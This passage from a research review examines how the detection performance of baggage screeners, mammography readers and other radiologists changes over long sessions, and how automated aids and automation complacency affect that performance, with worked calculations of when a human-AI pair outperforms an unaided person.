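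Buser's thesis reports a decline of only about two percentage points. That matches the change over the first 20 minutes, so the two accounts may describe different parts of the session. If the 87% figure is right, most of the loss occurred in the ten minutes beyond the European limit.

The 2023 trial tested longer sessions at an international airport. For 18 weeks, 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes in a room near the checkpoint, while 19 others continued with sessions of about 20 minutes. Screeners in the first group could end a session early if they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. The national aviation authority allowed the trial on condition that the researchers monitored detection and ended the trial if security was at risk.

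The two groups had almost identical hit rates, 85.5% in the long sessions and 85.7% in the short ones. But the groups were small and hit rates varied a lot between screeners, so the true difference could plausibly have been as large as four points in either direction.

A more detailed analysis looked at how hits changed within the longer sessions. It estimated the odds of finding a fictional threat, meaning the chance of a hit divided by the chance of a miss. The effect of time depended on task load, with an odds ratio of 0.869 for the interaction. This means that for each standard deviation by which task load exceeded the average, the effect of time on the odds was multiplied by 0.869, making the decline steeper. (The text of the paper prints the corresponding coefficient as +0.140, but an odds ratio below one requires a minus sign.)

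The odds ratios in the paper translate into the following hit rates. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation below and above the average time on task, and low and high loads are defined the same way.

| Task load | Hit rate early in a session | Hit rate late in a session |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| Average | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| High | 86.9% | 81.4% |

Buser and colleagues report that hits declined only at high load. The decline at average load was not statistically significant, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include a loss of about 3.6 points, so the result does not establish that detection was stable.

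The results also call for caution because the later minutes may come disproportionately from screeners who still felt fresh. Screeners could stop when they were tired, and they chose to end at least 129 of the 1,170 sessions. Task load is hard to interpret too, because it is measured in images viewed per minute, which depends on the screener's own speed as well as the flow of bags. Part of the decline at "high load" may come from screeners who were hurrying for some other reason.

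The final analysis in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) covered a much larger dataset of 642,035 TIP images, seen by 1,482 screeners at a European airport over two years. Sessions lasted no more than 25 minutes. Hits declined with time on task, again more steeply when the load was high.

The decline was small. At average load, each additional standard deviation of time multiplied the odds of a hit by 0.974, which lowers a hit rate of 86.9% by about 0.3 percentage points. If the images were spread evenly over a 20-minute session, a standard deviation would be just under six minutes, and the hit rate would fall from beginning to end by about 1 percentage point at average load, about 1.3 at high load and about 0.6 at low load.

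Detection varied much more between screeners than over a session. In the same model, a screener one standard deviation above the average would find about 92% of fictional threats, while one equally far below would find about 80%. This 12-point gap is roughly twelve times the loss over a session. Part of it may reflect how readily different screeners stop a bag, which can't be checked because the system provided no false alarm rates. Even so, choosing and training screeners well could probably improve detection more than shortening their sessions.

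The same screeners worked both at the checkpoint and in a quiet remote room. Their hit rate was 1.14 points higher in the remote room, but it declined just as quickly there. Noise and impatient passengers may therefore lower detection overall without causing the decline over time.

### Why screeners speed up

In most laboratory vigils, people respond more slowly as their detection gets worse, but screeners respond faster. Rubinstein ran three experiments to find out why (*Divergent response-time patterns in vigilance decrement tasks*, 2020). The difference depended mainly on how people had to respond to targets and non-targets, not on whether the task involved searching or whether a computer set the pace. In many vigils, for example, people press a key only when they notice a signal, whereas a screener has to give an answer for every bag.

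Under Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation resource theory, people gradually withdraw attention from a task that offers little reward. Baggage screeners would save effort by spending less time on each search, probably without deciding to. A shorter search is more likely to end before the screener reaches a suspicious object, so the screener says "clear" more often. Hits, false alarms and response times should then all fall, as they did in the four-hour study.

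The older theories explain this combination less well. If screeners had used up their mental resources, they should have needed more time to examine each bag, or at least no less. If boredom were the main cause, detection should have declined most when there were few bags to inspect, but the live studies found the steepest decline when there were many.

The 2023 trial provides some further support. As sessions went on, screeners rejected a slightly smaller share of bags and spent slightly less time on each image. At high load, the figures imply that hits fell by about 6% of their initial level and rejections by about 9%. If only the criterion had risen, false alarms should have fallen by a much larger proportion than hits. Leaving some bags, or parts of bags, unsearched would reduce both by similar proportions. Lapses could have the same effect, however, and the comparison is rough because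 rejections include hits as well as false alarms.

Latscha and colleagues found that screeners spent less and less time on images in which they missed the threat, but hardly any less on images in which they found it. This fits the idea that people give up sooner on bags that look harmless. The researchers think it fits less well with screeners simply trading accuracy for speed, or with a change in the criterion alone.

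Falling search times therefore favour Rubinstein's theory over depletion and boredom, but they do not prove that people are saving effort. People also search more briefly once they have learned that targets are rare. That could explain much of what happened in the hour-long experiment, where the prevalence was new to the screeners. That explanation is less convincing for experienced screeners at their usual checkpoint. Raising the reward for finding threats late in a session would be a good test. If screeners had been saving effort, their searches should become longer again.

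Night work affects screeners differently from long sessions. In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues analysed about four million decisions by 1,437 screeners. Those whose shifts started between midnight and six in the morning had slightly more false alarms than those who started between six and eight, but their hit rates did not differ significantly. In the long simulated sessions without breaks, false alarms became less common, so sleepiness probably does not fully explain the changes during a session.

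### Is the 20-minute rule justified?

None of these studies found a sudden drop at 20 minutes. The best estimate for ordinary sessions is that the hit rate falls gradually, by about one percentage point over 20 minutes. If it kept falling at that rate, the average hit rate over a 40-minute session would be only about half a point lower than over a 20-minute one. An airport that moved its screeners to a quiet room and doubled the length of their sessions might still have a slightly higher hit rate, because the room was associated with a gain of 1.14 points.

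Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Screeners in their trial seemed comfortable with this and reported no more distress than the control group. The 15 who answered a survey put the ideal length at about 32 minutes on average and said that continuing became difficult after about 39.

Busy periods are the main argument against a longer fixed limit. The Australian records and the 2023 trial both suggest that the hit rate at high load falls by about five points or more once sessions run past 20 minutes. Only 15% of the trial's images came at high load, so the effect on the airport's overall hit rate was small. But an attacker needs to get only one bag through, and could choose a busy hour.

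Baggage research gives little direct support for the 20-minute limit, but the evidence for replacing it is also thin. That evidence rests heavily on one trial with 22 screeners, who worked in a remote room and could stop when they wanted. The trial and the larger European analysis came from the same Swiss research group. A reasonable next step would be to allow 30 or 40 minutes in remote rooms when traffic is light, letting screeners stop earlier if they want, and to keep the 20-minute limit when traffic is heavy. There is less to gain from relaxing the limit at the checkpoint itself, where changing tasks takes little time.

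## Experts reading 200 mammograms without a break

Breast screening provides better data on real targets than baggage screening, where researchers have to rely on fictional threats and often have no record of false alarms. Follow-up tests show whether each woman called back had cancer, and cancer registries later record many of the cancers that readers missed. Some of the largest studies of time on task in expert searchers therefore come from mammography. The studies described here examined reading without AI.

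### Two readers working in opposite directions

England invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two qualified readers examine each woman's images separately, a system called double reading. The readers may be radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers. Each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, and a third reader or a group settles any disagreement.

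Two readers each work through the same batch of mammograms from about 35 women, and both normally start at the top of the list. If their attention fades as they go, both will be tired when they read the mammograms at the bottom.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) describes the CO-OPS trial, which tested a simple remedy. In a random half of the batches, the second reader worked in the opposite direction from the first, so that the two would be tired when reading different women's mammograms. In the other half, both readers worked in the same direction, sometimes backwards, so that a reader going backwards could not tell which group the batch belonged to. The trial ran for a year at each of 46 centres, where 360 readers examined the mammograms of 1,194,147 women.

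Reversing the order made no difference. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women in the reversed group and 0.87% in the other, and the two readers disagreed about equally often in both. The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference extended only to about one per 2,500.

This does not quite prove that readers have no vigilance decrement. A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decline to appear. Readers in the reversed group also departed from the set order in about one case in 12. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014), had predicted about one in 500. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, although the result was the same at the 16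 centres that hid it.

In the records of individual readers, the first reader's odds of finding a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case in a batch as at the first (odds ratio 0.99), but the share of women whom the first reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. An earlier study, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), reported a similar pattern among seven readers at one centre, who recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

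### Following readers for 200 cases

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), by much of the same team, used the trial's records to follow readers over longer sessions. The analysis covered 1,069,566 women and all 360 readers. Screening had found 8,761 cancers, and symptoms revealed another 2,046 within three years. The researchers used only the first reader's decisions, because the second reader could often see what the first had decided.

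The screening software recorded the time of each decision but not when people rested, so the researchers counted any gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions as a break. The case count continued across batches until a break, so a reader who finished three batches of 35 in a row would be at case 105. This method may have counted time spent on other work as a break, and it missed rests shorter than 20 minutes. The pattern was similar when the researchers set the minimum gap at ten minutes, one hour, three hours or eight hours.

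The rate at which readers found cancers did not change significantly over 200 cases, which take most readers more than two hours. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case and 3.24% at the 200th. The average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. The starting recall rate is lower than in the 2016 paper, partly because the later analysis left out the first case of each session and adjusted for women's age and screening history.

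In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would be 28,400 recalls, according to the 2024 paper. This figure probably overstates the effect on women, because arbitration overturns some individual readers' recommendations.

The paper describes the change as an improvement in accuracy, which is true in the sense that readers recalled fewer healthy women. But d′ stayed about the same, and only the criterion rose. A break partly reversed the rise. The recall rate started at about 5% in the first session after at least eight hours away from reading, and at 4.7% when the analysis also included sessions after shorter breaks.

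### Were the later cases or readers different?

The order of the women on the list cannot explain the fall in recalls, even if those later in the list had healthier-looking mammograms. The trial reversed batches, so some readers saw the mammograms at the bottom of the list first and others saw them last. Recalls and reading times fell in both orders.

Quick readers who recall few women may also work for longer. They would then contribute most of the later cases, and recalls would appear to fall even if no reader changed. To test this, the researchers looked only at sessions that reached a given number of cases, so the same sessions supplied both the early and late results. Recalls and reading times still fell.

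As in the trial of longer baggage sessions, people chose when to stop, and neither check accounts for that. Nobody knows how a reader who stopped at case 80 would have performed at case 150. The results describe experts who control their own pace and breaks, so they are not evidence that a manager could safely require everyone to read 200 cases.

The finding on cancer detection is also less precise than the size of the study suggests. The paper gives an odds ratio of 0.998 for every five further cases, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. This small effect compounds over the 40 such steps in 200 cases, so the best estimate is that the odds of finding a cancer fall by about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%.

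By the same calculation, any loss over the first 60 cases is at most about 7%. So the study is strong evidence against a large drop early in a session, but a slow loss over several hours remains possible.

### A small loss in Norway

Norway's screening programme also uses double reading, but it invites women every two years. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 148 radiologists' 2.9 million readings of mammograms from 610,104 women. They treated a gap of at least 15 minutes as the end of a batch. Radiologists scored each breast from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either radiologist sent the case to a joint discussion. The researchers counted such a score as a false alarm if the woman turned out not to have cancer.

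The first two columns of rates below come from the paper's statistical model, and d′ and c follow from them.

| Position in the batch | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

As in England, the criterion rose and d′ barely changed, but in Norway cancer detection also fell measurably. Radiologists found about four fewer cancers per 10,000 readings at the 200th position than at the 10th, and raised about 150 fewer false alarms.

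Some of the loss may come from the order of the cases rather than the radiologists' state. When waiting times were long, radiographers or first readers sometimes told the next reader about suspicious cases, who could then read them early. If the most obvious cancers moved to the front, the rest would be harder to find, and the hit rate would fall even if the radiologists read equally well throughout. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions and 3.8 per 1,000 after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues left the first three positions out of their model, but they could not reverse the reading order as the English trial did.

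The rise in misses also explains only part of the fall in cancers found. The study counted a miss only when the other radiologist had flagged the cancer. Such misses rose by about one per 10,000 readings, while detections fell by four per 10,000. Either the later cases included fewer cancers, or both radiologists overlooked more of them. Data on cancers that appeared between screenings might have shown which, but Backmann and colleagues had none. Without those data, cancers that both radiologists missed went uncounted, so the true hit rates were probably lower than those in the table.

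### Ending the search sooner and wanting more evidence

The 2024 paper explains the English results with the multiple-decision model, which Jeremy Wolfe and Michael Van Wert developed to explain why people miss rare targets. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* describes the model as a series of yes-or-no decisions, in which the searcher looks at one object at a time and decides whether it is the target. The searcher says yes if the evidence exceeds a criterion and otherwise moves on to another object. If the search reaches a quitting threshold before the searcher finds a target, the searcher declares the image clear.

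In these terms, the low-prevalence effect combines a stricter criterion with a lower quitting threshold. Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues propose that the same two changes occur during a reading session. Their proposal fits the shorter reading times, the fall in recalls and the stable d′. It also fits the Norwegian results, although Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for only 17% of the fall in cancers found. If the model is right, the stricter criterion may have contributed more to that fall than faster reading did.

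A quitting threshold applies most naturally to separate images. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* that such a threshold does not directly explain misses on a display that people monitor continuously. This is one more reason not to expect mammography to follow the pattern of a radar watch.

The model explains less well why the process starts again after a break. Backmann and colleagues suggest that readers expect cancer less after a long run of normal images, although experienced readers already know how rare it is. The lack of prompt feedback is another difficulty for this explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes several experiments in which rare targets made people more cautious only when they learned whether their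 answers were right, but a mammography reader may not hear about a missed cancer for years.

### One shift, two outcomes

The harm from a stricter criterion depends on which women fall between the old cut-off and the new one. Suppose the change spares 150 women in every 10,000 a recall. If four of them have cancer, the programme loses four detections. All 150 are more likely to be healthy when readers have been recalling women on very faint signs, or when most cancers are obvious enough to exceed either cut-off.

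The 2024 paper suggests that English readers may have been recalling women because of faint signs, but comparing the two programmes gives this little support. Early in a session, English readers recalled about 4.7% of women, while Norwegian radiologists gave a positive score to about 5.8%. These decisions are not equivalent, because a positive score in Norway led only to a discussion. Still, the English readers do not look unusually quick to recall women. The three-year gap between screenings in England may matter more, because it gives cancers longer to grow and become visible.

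The English and Norwegian results may also not really differ. English screening found 82 cancers per 10,000 women, so a fall of 8% over 200 cases would mean roughly six fewer per 10,000. An 8% fall is close to the Norwegian loss of about 10%. The English result was not statistically significant, but it does not contradict the Norwegian one.

The two teams nevertheless give different advice. Backmann and colleagues say their results might suggest batches of about 60 to 70, while the English team recommends letting experts read up to 200 cases in a row and choose when to take breaks. European guidelines from 2006 had warned, based largely on expert opinion, that performance deteriorates after 30 to 40 minutes. The newer evidence supports letting readers decide rather than requiring them to stop at that point. Whether very long sessions are desirable is partly a question of values, since the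 Norwegian figures work out to nearly 40 fewer false alarms for each detection lost.

### Test sessions and full working days

Experiments with prepared sets of images have sometimes found much larger declines. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six earlier studies by the order in which readers saw the cases. The hit rate for lung nodules fell by 41 percentage points over 100 chest CT scans. Those scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, which made the task more like a vigilance task. The hit rate did not fall significantly in sessions of 50 mammograms, and it rose by 15 points in sessions of 27. Most of the studies used only a few different case orders, so harder cases may have come late in some studies.

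Other experiments compare the same radiologists before and after a day's work. In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) gave 40 radiologists and trainees 60 sets of bone X-rays, half of them with fractures. They measured accuracy as the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen fracture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. It fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 afterwards. Because this measure doesn't depend on the reader's cut-off for reporting a fracture, the fall suggests that readers became worse at telling fractures from normal cases, not just more reluctant to report them.

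The readers' eyes also focused less accurately after work. Late in the day, the readers took longer to view the images and to first look at the fractures, according to *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*. Readers speed up during a screening session, so a tiring day and a long session seem to affect people differently.

*Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2012) found a similar drop in accuracy with lung scans. According to *Fatigue in radiology*, a review by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), the drop occurred only in trainees, whose accuracy fell from 79% to 75%. In a third experiment, radiologists who had worked for eight hours were as good as rested colleagues at finding major fractures. Night work had a larger effect. In a study of 12 radiologists and trainees,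 accuracy was 0.926 during the day and 0.806 after an overnight shift.

Experience may therefore explain part of the contrast with breast screening, where every reader is fully qualified and examines at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Mistakes also have less serious consequences in an experiment, where they harm nobody. Screening readers can also stop partway through a set, which people in an experiment usually can't do.

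In *Take a break*, Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023) studied 45 breast screening readers who examined 40 cases in just under two hours. The cases used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin layers. Readers who took no break felt more tired and blinked more slowly than those who did, but both groups had an accuracy of 87%. Without a break, the median hit rate fell from 100% in the first half to 90% in the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. There were only 19 cancers, so ten points is about one more missed cancer per reader. The researchers did not assign breaks at random, and the two groups came mostly from different hospitals.

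Records from routine hospital work suggest that very long shifts do reduce accuracy. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton cite a study of trainees on shifts of more than ten hours, in which serious discrepancies between preliminary and final reports rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations also linked longer shifts and heavier workloads to more such discrepancies.

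The time of day seems to matter less. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen et al., 2023) found no statistically significant increase in errors on evening or night shifts, although according to a later correction, trainees made more errors at night. In the emergency department described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior radiologists corrected night reports no more often than daytime ones. The night staff had fewer reports to write per hour, and the hospital limited shifts to 12 hours with compulsory rest before and after. A screening centre could likewise limit the length of its readers' working day, while letting them decide how long to read at a stretch.

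## Laboratory tests of automated cues and of automation that rarely fails

Laboratory experiments have compared people working with and without automated help, some in sessions long enough for detection to decline. Their results seem to conflict. The vigilance decrement disappeared when an automated voice announced each coming signal, but when automation with constant reliability took over the monitoring, people became worse at noticing the failures it missed.

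### A voice that announces the signal

In a 1999 experiment by Edward Hitchcock and his colleagues, observers watched a simulated air traffic control display for planes on a collision course. Detection stayed level in observers who received reliable cues and fell considerably in those who received none, according to *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009).

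A second experiment, published in 2003, varied how reliable the cue was. For 40 minutes, the display showed the planes for 0.3 seconds every two seconds. The cue was a recorded voice saying "LOOK", which meant that a collision course should appear in one of the next five displays, or within about ten seconds. The cues were always right for one group, 80% reliable for a second and 40% reliable for a third, while a fourth group had no cues. The researchers told each cued group how reliable its cues were. The group without cues heard "LOGGED" after each response, so that everyone heard a voice during the task.

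The four groups performed similarly at first. Detection then remained stable in the group with perfect (100% reliable) cues and declined in the other three. By the end, the 100% group was clearly best, followed by the 80%, 40% and no-cue groups.

Joel Warm, one of the researchers, warned in the University of Cincinnati's *The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue* (2003) that cues in real systems must be highly reliable, or they may take up a lot of attention without bringing any real benefit. His warning goes further than the experiment's results, since even the 40% group was still doing better at the end than the group without cues. But only perfect cues prevented the decline, and the computer could give them only because it had created the planes.

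The researchers attributed the benefit to less depletion of mental resources, because observers with perfect cues need to look only after the voice, whereas everyone else has to keep watching. Different expectations could have a similar effect. After a perfect cue, one of the next five displays contains a signal, a 20% chance per display. If "80%" and "40%" mean the share of cues that a signal followed, the chance per display is 16% and 8% for the less reliable cues. Expecting signals more often lowers the criterion for reporting one, so this alone could put the groups in the same order. It would not easily explain why the groups performed equally at the start, although observers without cues may have needed time to learn how rare the signals were.

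### Blood flow in the brain

Hitchcock and colleagues also looked for signs of depletion, using ultrasound to measure how fast blood flowed through an artery on each side of the brain. Flow slowed during the task. When the planes were a faint grey, flow on the right side slowed least with perfect cues and most without cues. Cues made no difference on the left side, or on either side when the planes were dark and easy to see.

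Mehta and Parasuraman (2013), in *Neuroergonomics*, write that blood flow exactly matched the pattern of detection, but they do not mention that the match appeared in only one of these four conditions. Warm and colleagues had expected the effect on the right side, which earlier work had linked to vigilance. They suggest that such changes are measurable only when the task is demanding enough.

Two of their other findings make the depletion explanation less convincing. First, blood flow stayed level in people who looked at the display without having to do anything. Observers with perfect cues also had long periods with little to do, so their steadier blood flow may mean that they were working less. Second, in a 12-minute vigil, detection declined while blood flow and blood oxygen remained stable. Warm and colleagues think these measures may need more time to change, but then they would lag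 behind the decline they are supposed to explain.

### Gauges that a computer watches

Automation can also take over the monitoring, leaving the person to step in when it fails. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how this change from active controller to passive supervisor makes it harder for people to predict what the system will do and to take in new information.

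Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the effect on 40 people in a flight simulation. Participants kept a moving target on course by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. Each person completed four 30-minute sessions.

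After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation kept changing in reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. Automation therefore caused complacency only when other work competed for attention.

This makes the result harder to apply to screening, because a radiologist reading mammograms has no separate task like managing fuel. But the marked and unmarked parts of an image may compete for the radiologist's attention in a similar way, especially if there are many images still to read.

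Real automation may fail much less often than the simulated routine did, so Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman studied a single failure in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). The automation failed once in a 30-minute session, either early or late. This failure was in effect the rare target, and fewer people noticed it when it came late. Each person had only one failure to detect, so the result gives little indication of whether people had become more cautious about reporting a failure or had stopped looking.

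### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute these results to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people attend less to the automated task and more to those only they can do. If nothing goes wrong, they have no reason to shift their attention back and may check the automated task even less.

The same process can contribute to automation bias. Someone who has not examined an image closely may overlook what the aid missed or fail to notice that one of its marks is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

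This account predicts a smaller benefit from breaks than the depletion account does. Rest should help someone who has run out of mental resources more than someone who is fully alert but has learned that the automation rarely needs checking.

### Is it a mistake to look less?

Looking less often at a reliable system may be sensible, because checking takes time and most checks find nothing. Even someone who checks as much as they should will miss some failures, so a low detection rate does not prove complacency. To show complacency, researchers need to know how much checking was worthwhile.

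*Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a way to calculate this for a worker who checks drafts produced by AI. The paper borrows a law from search theory, in which the chance of not yet having found a defect falls exponentially as the search goes on. In a simplified version of the model, let q be the chance that a defect is present, κ the average time needed to find one, and D the cost of letting one through, expressed as working time. The best checking time V is then:

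V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / D

If q is below q†, checking costs more than it saves and the best time is zero.

Suppose that a target the aid missed takes ten seconds to find on average and that letting one through does as much harm as losing 1,000 seconds of work, so that q† is 1%. If 4% of the images that the aid leaves unmarked contain a target, the best checking time is about 14 seconds per image, and targets escape in 1% of these images. A person who thinks the aid makes only a tenth as many mistakes as it does would estimate 0.4%, which is below q†, and not check at all, so all the targets would escape. If the true share were 20%, the same person would check for about 7 seconds instead of 30 and let through ten times as many targets. *Counting the Bandages* proves more generally that trusting the AI too much never makes the worker slower and never reduces the number of targets that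 escape.

The right amount of checking therefore depends heavily on how much harm a miss does, and to whom. If an aid marked 90% of the cancers in British breast screening, where the prevalence is 0.86%, fewer than one in a thousand of all mammograms would contain a cancer it had missed. With an average search of ten seconds, checking would be worthwhile only if finding a missed cancer were worth more than about three hours of a radiologist's time. It surely is for the patient. But a reader with a long list to finish feels the extra seconds sooner than the consequences of a miss, so looking less can be reasonable for the reader but a bad policy for the screening programme.

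*A SAMPLING MODEL TO ASCERTAIN AUTOMATION-INDUCED COMPLACENCY IN MULTI-TASK ENVIRONMENTS* applied a model of optimal checking to earlier data from a flight simulation. Under this model, people should have checked the automated task in the same way regardless of its reliability. Those with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently, which suggests that they were not simply saving effort in a sensible way. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

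Another reply to the objection is that sensible checking depends on a fairly accurate idea of how often the system fails. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment in which people supervised AI agents, participants often expressed high confidence after missing a defect that gave no visible sign, and they did not adjust their confidence after seeing the outcome.

Scrutiny also seemed to fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, and *Looks Fine to Me* treats the pattern as suggestive. One correct task is little evidence that an agent has become reliable, so participants had little reason to check less carefully. The result also fits the 1993 experiment, where changes in reliability may have kept reminding people that the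 automation could fail.

Making an aid less consistent on purpose would be a poor remedy, though. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants classified shapes with automated advice. The advice made them more efficient on difficult items when its reliability stayed constant within a block, but the gain was less apparent when reliable advice, unreliable advice and no advice came in random order.

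It is often right to check a reliable system less, but people seem to decide how much to check based more on their latest experience and the pressure of other work than on the system's actual error rate.

### When the pair beats the person

The cueing and complacency experiments measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Hitchcock and colleagues counted all the signals people detected, with or without a cue. Parasuraman and colleagues counted how many of the automation's failures people caught. A person can become much worse at catching the automation's failures while the two together still find more targets than the person would alone.

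Suppose that an aid finds a share a of the targets, and that the person finds a share h′ of the rest. Together they find:

a + (1 − a)h′

This is better than an unaided hit rate of h only if

a > (h − h′) / (1 − h′)

If a person finds 70% of targets unaided but only 20% of those an aid misses, the aid must find more than 62.5% of all targets for the two together to do better than the person alone. That threshold falls to 40% if the person still finds half of the targets the aid misses, and rises to 70% if the person stops looking and only accepts the aid's marks.

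| Share of targets the aid finds | Hit rate together, person still finds 70% of the rest | Hit rate together, person finds only 20% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 60% |
| 62.5% | 88.8% | 70% |
| 80% | 94% | 84% |
| 95% | 98.5% | 96% |

With an aid that finds 80% of targets, a complacent person finds 84%, much better than the 70% they would find alone. Comparing only those last two figures hides the effect of complacency, without which the pair could miss 6% of targets instead of 16%. As the aid improves, the difference in percentage points shrinks, but complacency still multiplies the number of misses by about 2.7.

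The same formula can be applied to changes over a session. Suppose that an unaided person's hit rate falls from 80% to 70%, and that complacency reduces the share of the aid's missed targets that an aided person finds from 70% to 20%. With an aid that finds 80% of targets, the combined hit rate falls from 94% to 84%, the same ten-point decline from a higher starting point. With an aid that finds only half of the targets, the combined rate falls from 85% to 60%, so the pair starts 5 points above the unaided person and ends 10 points below.

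Any fall in h′ lowers the combined hit rate by only (1 − a) times as much. If an aid finds 80% of targets, h′ would have to fall more than five times as fast as the unaided hit rate for the aid to make the decline steeper. With a perfect aid, h′ has no effect on the combined hit rate, which is consistent with the steady performance of the group with perfect cues.

A tired person may also start the session with a low h′. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes naval operators who search seabed data for threats but must first deploy and monitor the autonomous vehicles that collect it. They may have been awake for a long time before they look at the first image.

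The calculation assumes that people accept every correct mark. If they dismiss one in ten, the aid in the original example needs to find about 71% of targets instead of 62.5%. This matters most when an aid produces many false alarms and people learn to ignore it. The formula also leaves out the harm false alarms cause.

The figures in the middle column of the table are also based on the assumption that the targets the aid misses are no harder for a person to find than the others. But both the aid and the person may miss a faint crack or an unusual tumour. Suppose the aid finds 80% of all targets, and an unaided person finds 80% of those but only 30% of the ones the aid misses. The person's overall hit rate alone is still 70%, but even with full attention the pair would find 86% of targets, not the 94% expected under the table's assumption. If they actually found 84%, complacency would have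 lowered the hit rate by two points, not ten. A low h′ therefore does not prove complacency unless researchers have also tested people without the aid on the same missed targets.

### Inspecting games and bridges with AI

Newer experiments have tested AI aids on tasks closer to visual screening. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects in video games, some with help from an AI that interprets images. The help raised accuracy, including on subtle and hard-to-see defects. But people performed worse when the AI described a scene wrongly or misjudged it. Also giving them detailed background knowledge reduced some of this harm, perhaps because they then had an independent basis for disagreeing with the AI.

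Bridge inspectors do a similar task when they look for cracks and other damage, and drones can now film places that are hard to reach. In *Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems*, Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard had 28 people view a virtual bridge through a headset, as if from a drone that flew itself. An imperfect aid marked targets with a full box, the corners of a box or an outline, and some trials had no marks.

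People scored more hits with full boxes or corners than without marks, but the difference for outlines was not statistically significant. The fall in misses was not significant for any type of mark, so the benefit is less certain than it would seem judging by hits alone. False alarms did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked trials. The target's visibility against the bridge had a more consistent effect, and hits differed significantly between all three levels of visibility.

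Dalilian and Nembhard (2024), in *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, compared simulated drone inspections with and without an AI aid that was 80% accurate. They recorded where participants looked and biometric signs of their mental state. Factors that influenced performance included vigilance, the intensity of mental processing, and the efficiency of visual scanning. They also identified gaze patterns associated with a higher chance of missing damage in each condition. These findings link participants' states to their mistakes, but they don't show whether AI made detection decline faster or more slowly.

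An accuracy of 80% is also a poor guide to how many cracks an aid finds. If ten of 100 bridge views show cracks, an aid could reach 80% by marking all ten cracked views and 20 sound ones, or by missing every crack and marking ten sound views. The value of a in the break-even formula would be 100% for the first aid and zero for the second.

Dalilian's doctoral thesis, *Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance* (2024), used an inspector's brain recordings, eye movements and use of the drone controls to train neural networks to predict when that person would miss a crack. Such a system could prompt an inspector to look again even when the AI aid had found nothing, which is when a complacent inspector is least likely to do so unprompted.

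## Machine-guided reading of cervical smears

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer used automated aids on a large scale long before deep learning. For a cervical smear, or Pap test, a doctor or nurse collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory spreads them on a glass slide. American laboratories examined about 65 million Pap tests a year, according to the pathologist Tarik Elsheikh (2015), and his estimates imply that imaging systems guided the reading of around 30 million of them. These systems made reading much faster, but laboratories used part of the time saved to read more slides.

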